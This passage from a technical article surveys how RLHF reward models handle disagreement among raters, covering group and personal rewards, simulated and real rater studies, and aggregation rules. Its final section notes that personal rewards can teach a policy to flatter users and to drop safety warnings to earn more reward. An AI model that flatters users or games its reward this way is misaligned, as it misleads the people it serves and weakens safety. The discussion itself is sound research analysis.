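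An additional training step uses labels of good, normal and bad to move the probability towards the matching part of the scale, much as the anchors do. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 68.9 on three benchmarks, compared with 64.3 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. The two started from different language models, so the gap may not be due to the method alone. The Bradley-Terry model scored higher on PPE-P, 68.3 to 64.6.

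*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* argues that several peaks let the model capture disagreement among raters. The formula allows for this, but accuracy on benchmarks with one preferred response can't show whether the peaks match groups of people who actually disagree.

### A reward for each group or each person

A distribution shows that people disagree about a response but not who holds which view. To keep that information, a developer has to record which rater made each choice and train more than one reward function.

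Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min method trains one reward model per group. The groups need no labels in advance. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to the choices of its own raters, and repeats. It then trains one policy to maximise

$$\min_u \operatorname{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$, and $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the policy and the model it started from.

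Suppose 80% of raters want short answers and 20% want long ones, and the scores of three possible answers are as follows.

| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Weighted average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.60 | 0.0 |
| Long | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.0 |
| Short, with details at the end | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.26 | 1.2 |

Maximising the average produces the short answer, while maximising the lower score produces the compromise. Maximising the lower score would still produce the compromise if the minority were 2% of raters. That is the purpose of the rule, but a few careless raters could also steer the policy if they ended up in a group of their own. The choice also depends on putting the two groups' scores on a common scale.

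*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) models each person's tastes individually instead of sorting people into fixed groups. One network takes some of a person's past comparisons and produces a short list of numbers, $z$, that describes their tastes. A reward model then scores responses as $r(x,y,z)$, so the same response can get different scores for different people. The two networks train together on the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty that keeps $z$ close to a standard distribution, which stops the first network from storing every quirk of every rater.

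A new user has to make a few comparisons before the system has any data on their preferences. If each person supplies only a few, the reward model may also learn not to use $z$ and again apply one reward function to everyone.

### Tests with simulated people

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated people. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate both groups of raters in their larger experiment. Poddar and colleagues simulated the users in their language experiments, for example by having each one care most about a particular quality such as honesty. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes PERSONA, a dataset with 1,500 simulated users, built to study how models can serve diverse preferences.

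Researchers know what each simulated user wants, so they can check whether a method has found the right groups. Simulated users also make the task easier because they are consistent. One who prefers short answers chooses them every time, while in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* real people repeated only 68% of their choices three days later. These tests show that the algorithms work when people fall into distinct and consistent groups, but not whether real raters do.

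### Tests with real raters

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. The prompts all concerned gender, and many were hostile. An unfiltered language model wrote the responses, in some cases with instructions such as to answer as a believer in patriarchy.

On average, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, and Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White participants'. These effects are modest when expressed as probabilities. If 50% of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would.

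The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings, with equal amounts of data per group. They scored the results with GPT-4o-mini. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046.

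The choice of raters affects the policy slightly. The differences don't show that one group's ratings are better, because GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's judgments on 50 responses with two experts, who agreed with them 85% of the time.

People within the same group also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, which would be 1 if raters agreed fully, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group. A reward model for women, or for conservatives, would therefore still average over most of the disagreement that a model for everyone would.

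Ali and colleagues also used the toxicity ratings from all participants to compare five ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each changed the policy's toxicity score.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

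The researchers conclude that majority votes discard useful information about disagreement. Some of the differences may reflect the amount of data. Raters gave identical ratings to only about 15% of responses, so requiring full agreement leaves little training data. The comparison between averages and majorities is more informative, because each gives one rating per response. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5 for toxicity, the majority rating is 1 and the rounded average is 2, so the average partly reflects the third person's rating. With about three raters and five possible ratings, many responses will also have no majority.

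The rating scale mattered less. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging points on the five-point scale, so the test shows what is lost when a developer simplifies ratings already collected. People who see only two options might answer differently.

Each of these policies was still trained to behave the same way for everyone. Less toxic output is evidence that the additional ratings helped, but it doesn't show that the policy still reflects a minority's view. Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity less than training on toxicity alone (0.159 compared with 0.243), and emotional awareness improved about as much either way.

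### One number, chosen groups and flattery

The most basic objection is that a policy needs a single number to maximise. The developer must therefore reduce any distribution or set of groups to one reward before training, and the disagreement is then no longer visible. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this by using the bottom 1% of the distribution, and Chakraborty and colleagues by using the worst-off group.

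One defense of these methods is that they make the reduction to a single reward a separate step. A developer can compare several rules on the same reward model and justify the choice, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss applies a Borda count even if no one chose it. Developers can also use disagreement without including it in the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the responses with the widest distributions before releasing a system. A developer could also have the policy ask users how long or detailed a response they want on prompts where raters disagree.

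The policy doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Ali and colleagues describe three proposals by Sorensen and colleagues: models that a user can steer towards a perspective, models whose answers match the spread of views in a population, and models that present several reasonable responses. A steerable model still maximises one number, but a different one for each user. Matching the population is odd for advice, since a person who asks once gets one of the population's views at random. Presenting several responses makes the answer longer, and raters may reward it just for its length.

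Someone also has to choose the groups. A developer who sorts raters by gender or politics decides that these differences matter more than, say, expertise. Automatic grouping avoids those labels, but the developer still picks the number of groups, and if there are too few, a small minority is merged into a larger group. Ordinary reward models put everyone into one group, which is also a choice, so the same objection applies to them. The low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups is a better reason to be wary of demographic categories.

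Personal rewards avoid the need to choose groups, but they may teach a policy to flatter. If a user tends to prefer responses that agree with them, a reward fitted to that user's choices will score agreement higher. Pooled comparisons have this problem to a lesser degree because different people's opinions partly cancel out.

A developer could limit the personal part of the reward to matters of taste, such as length, format and technical level, and use a shared reward for accuracy and safety. The personal part would probably cover many disagreements, since differences over length and detail were the most common in Zhang and colleagues' catalogue. The two parts are hard to separate, though. A user who always picks the shorter answer will get a reward that favours short answers, and a policy trained on it can earn more reward by dropping a warning from the end of an answer.
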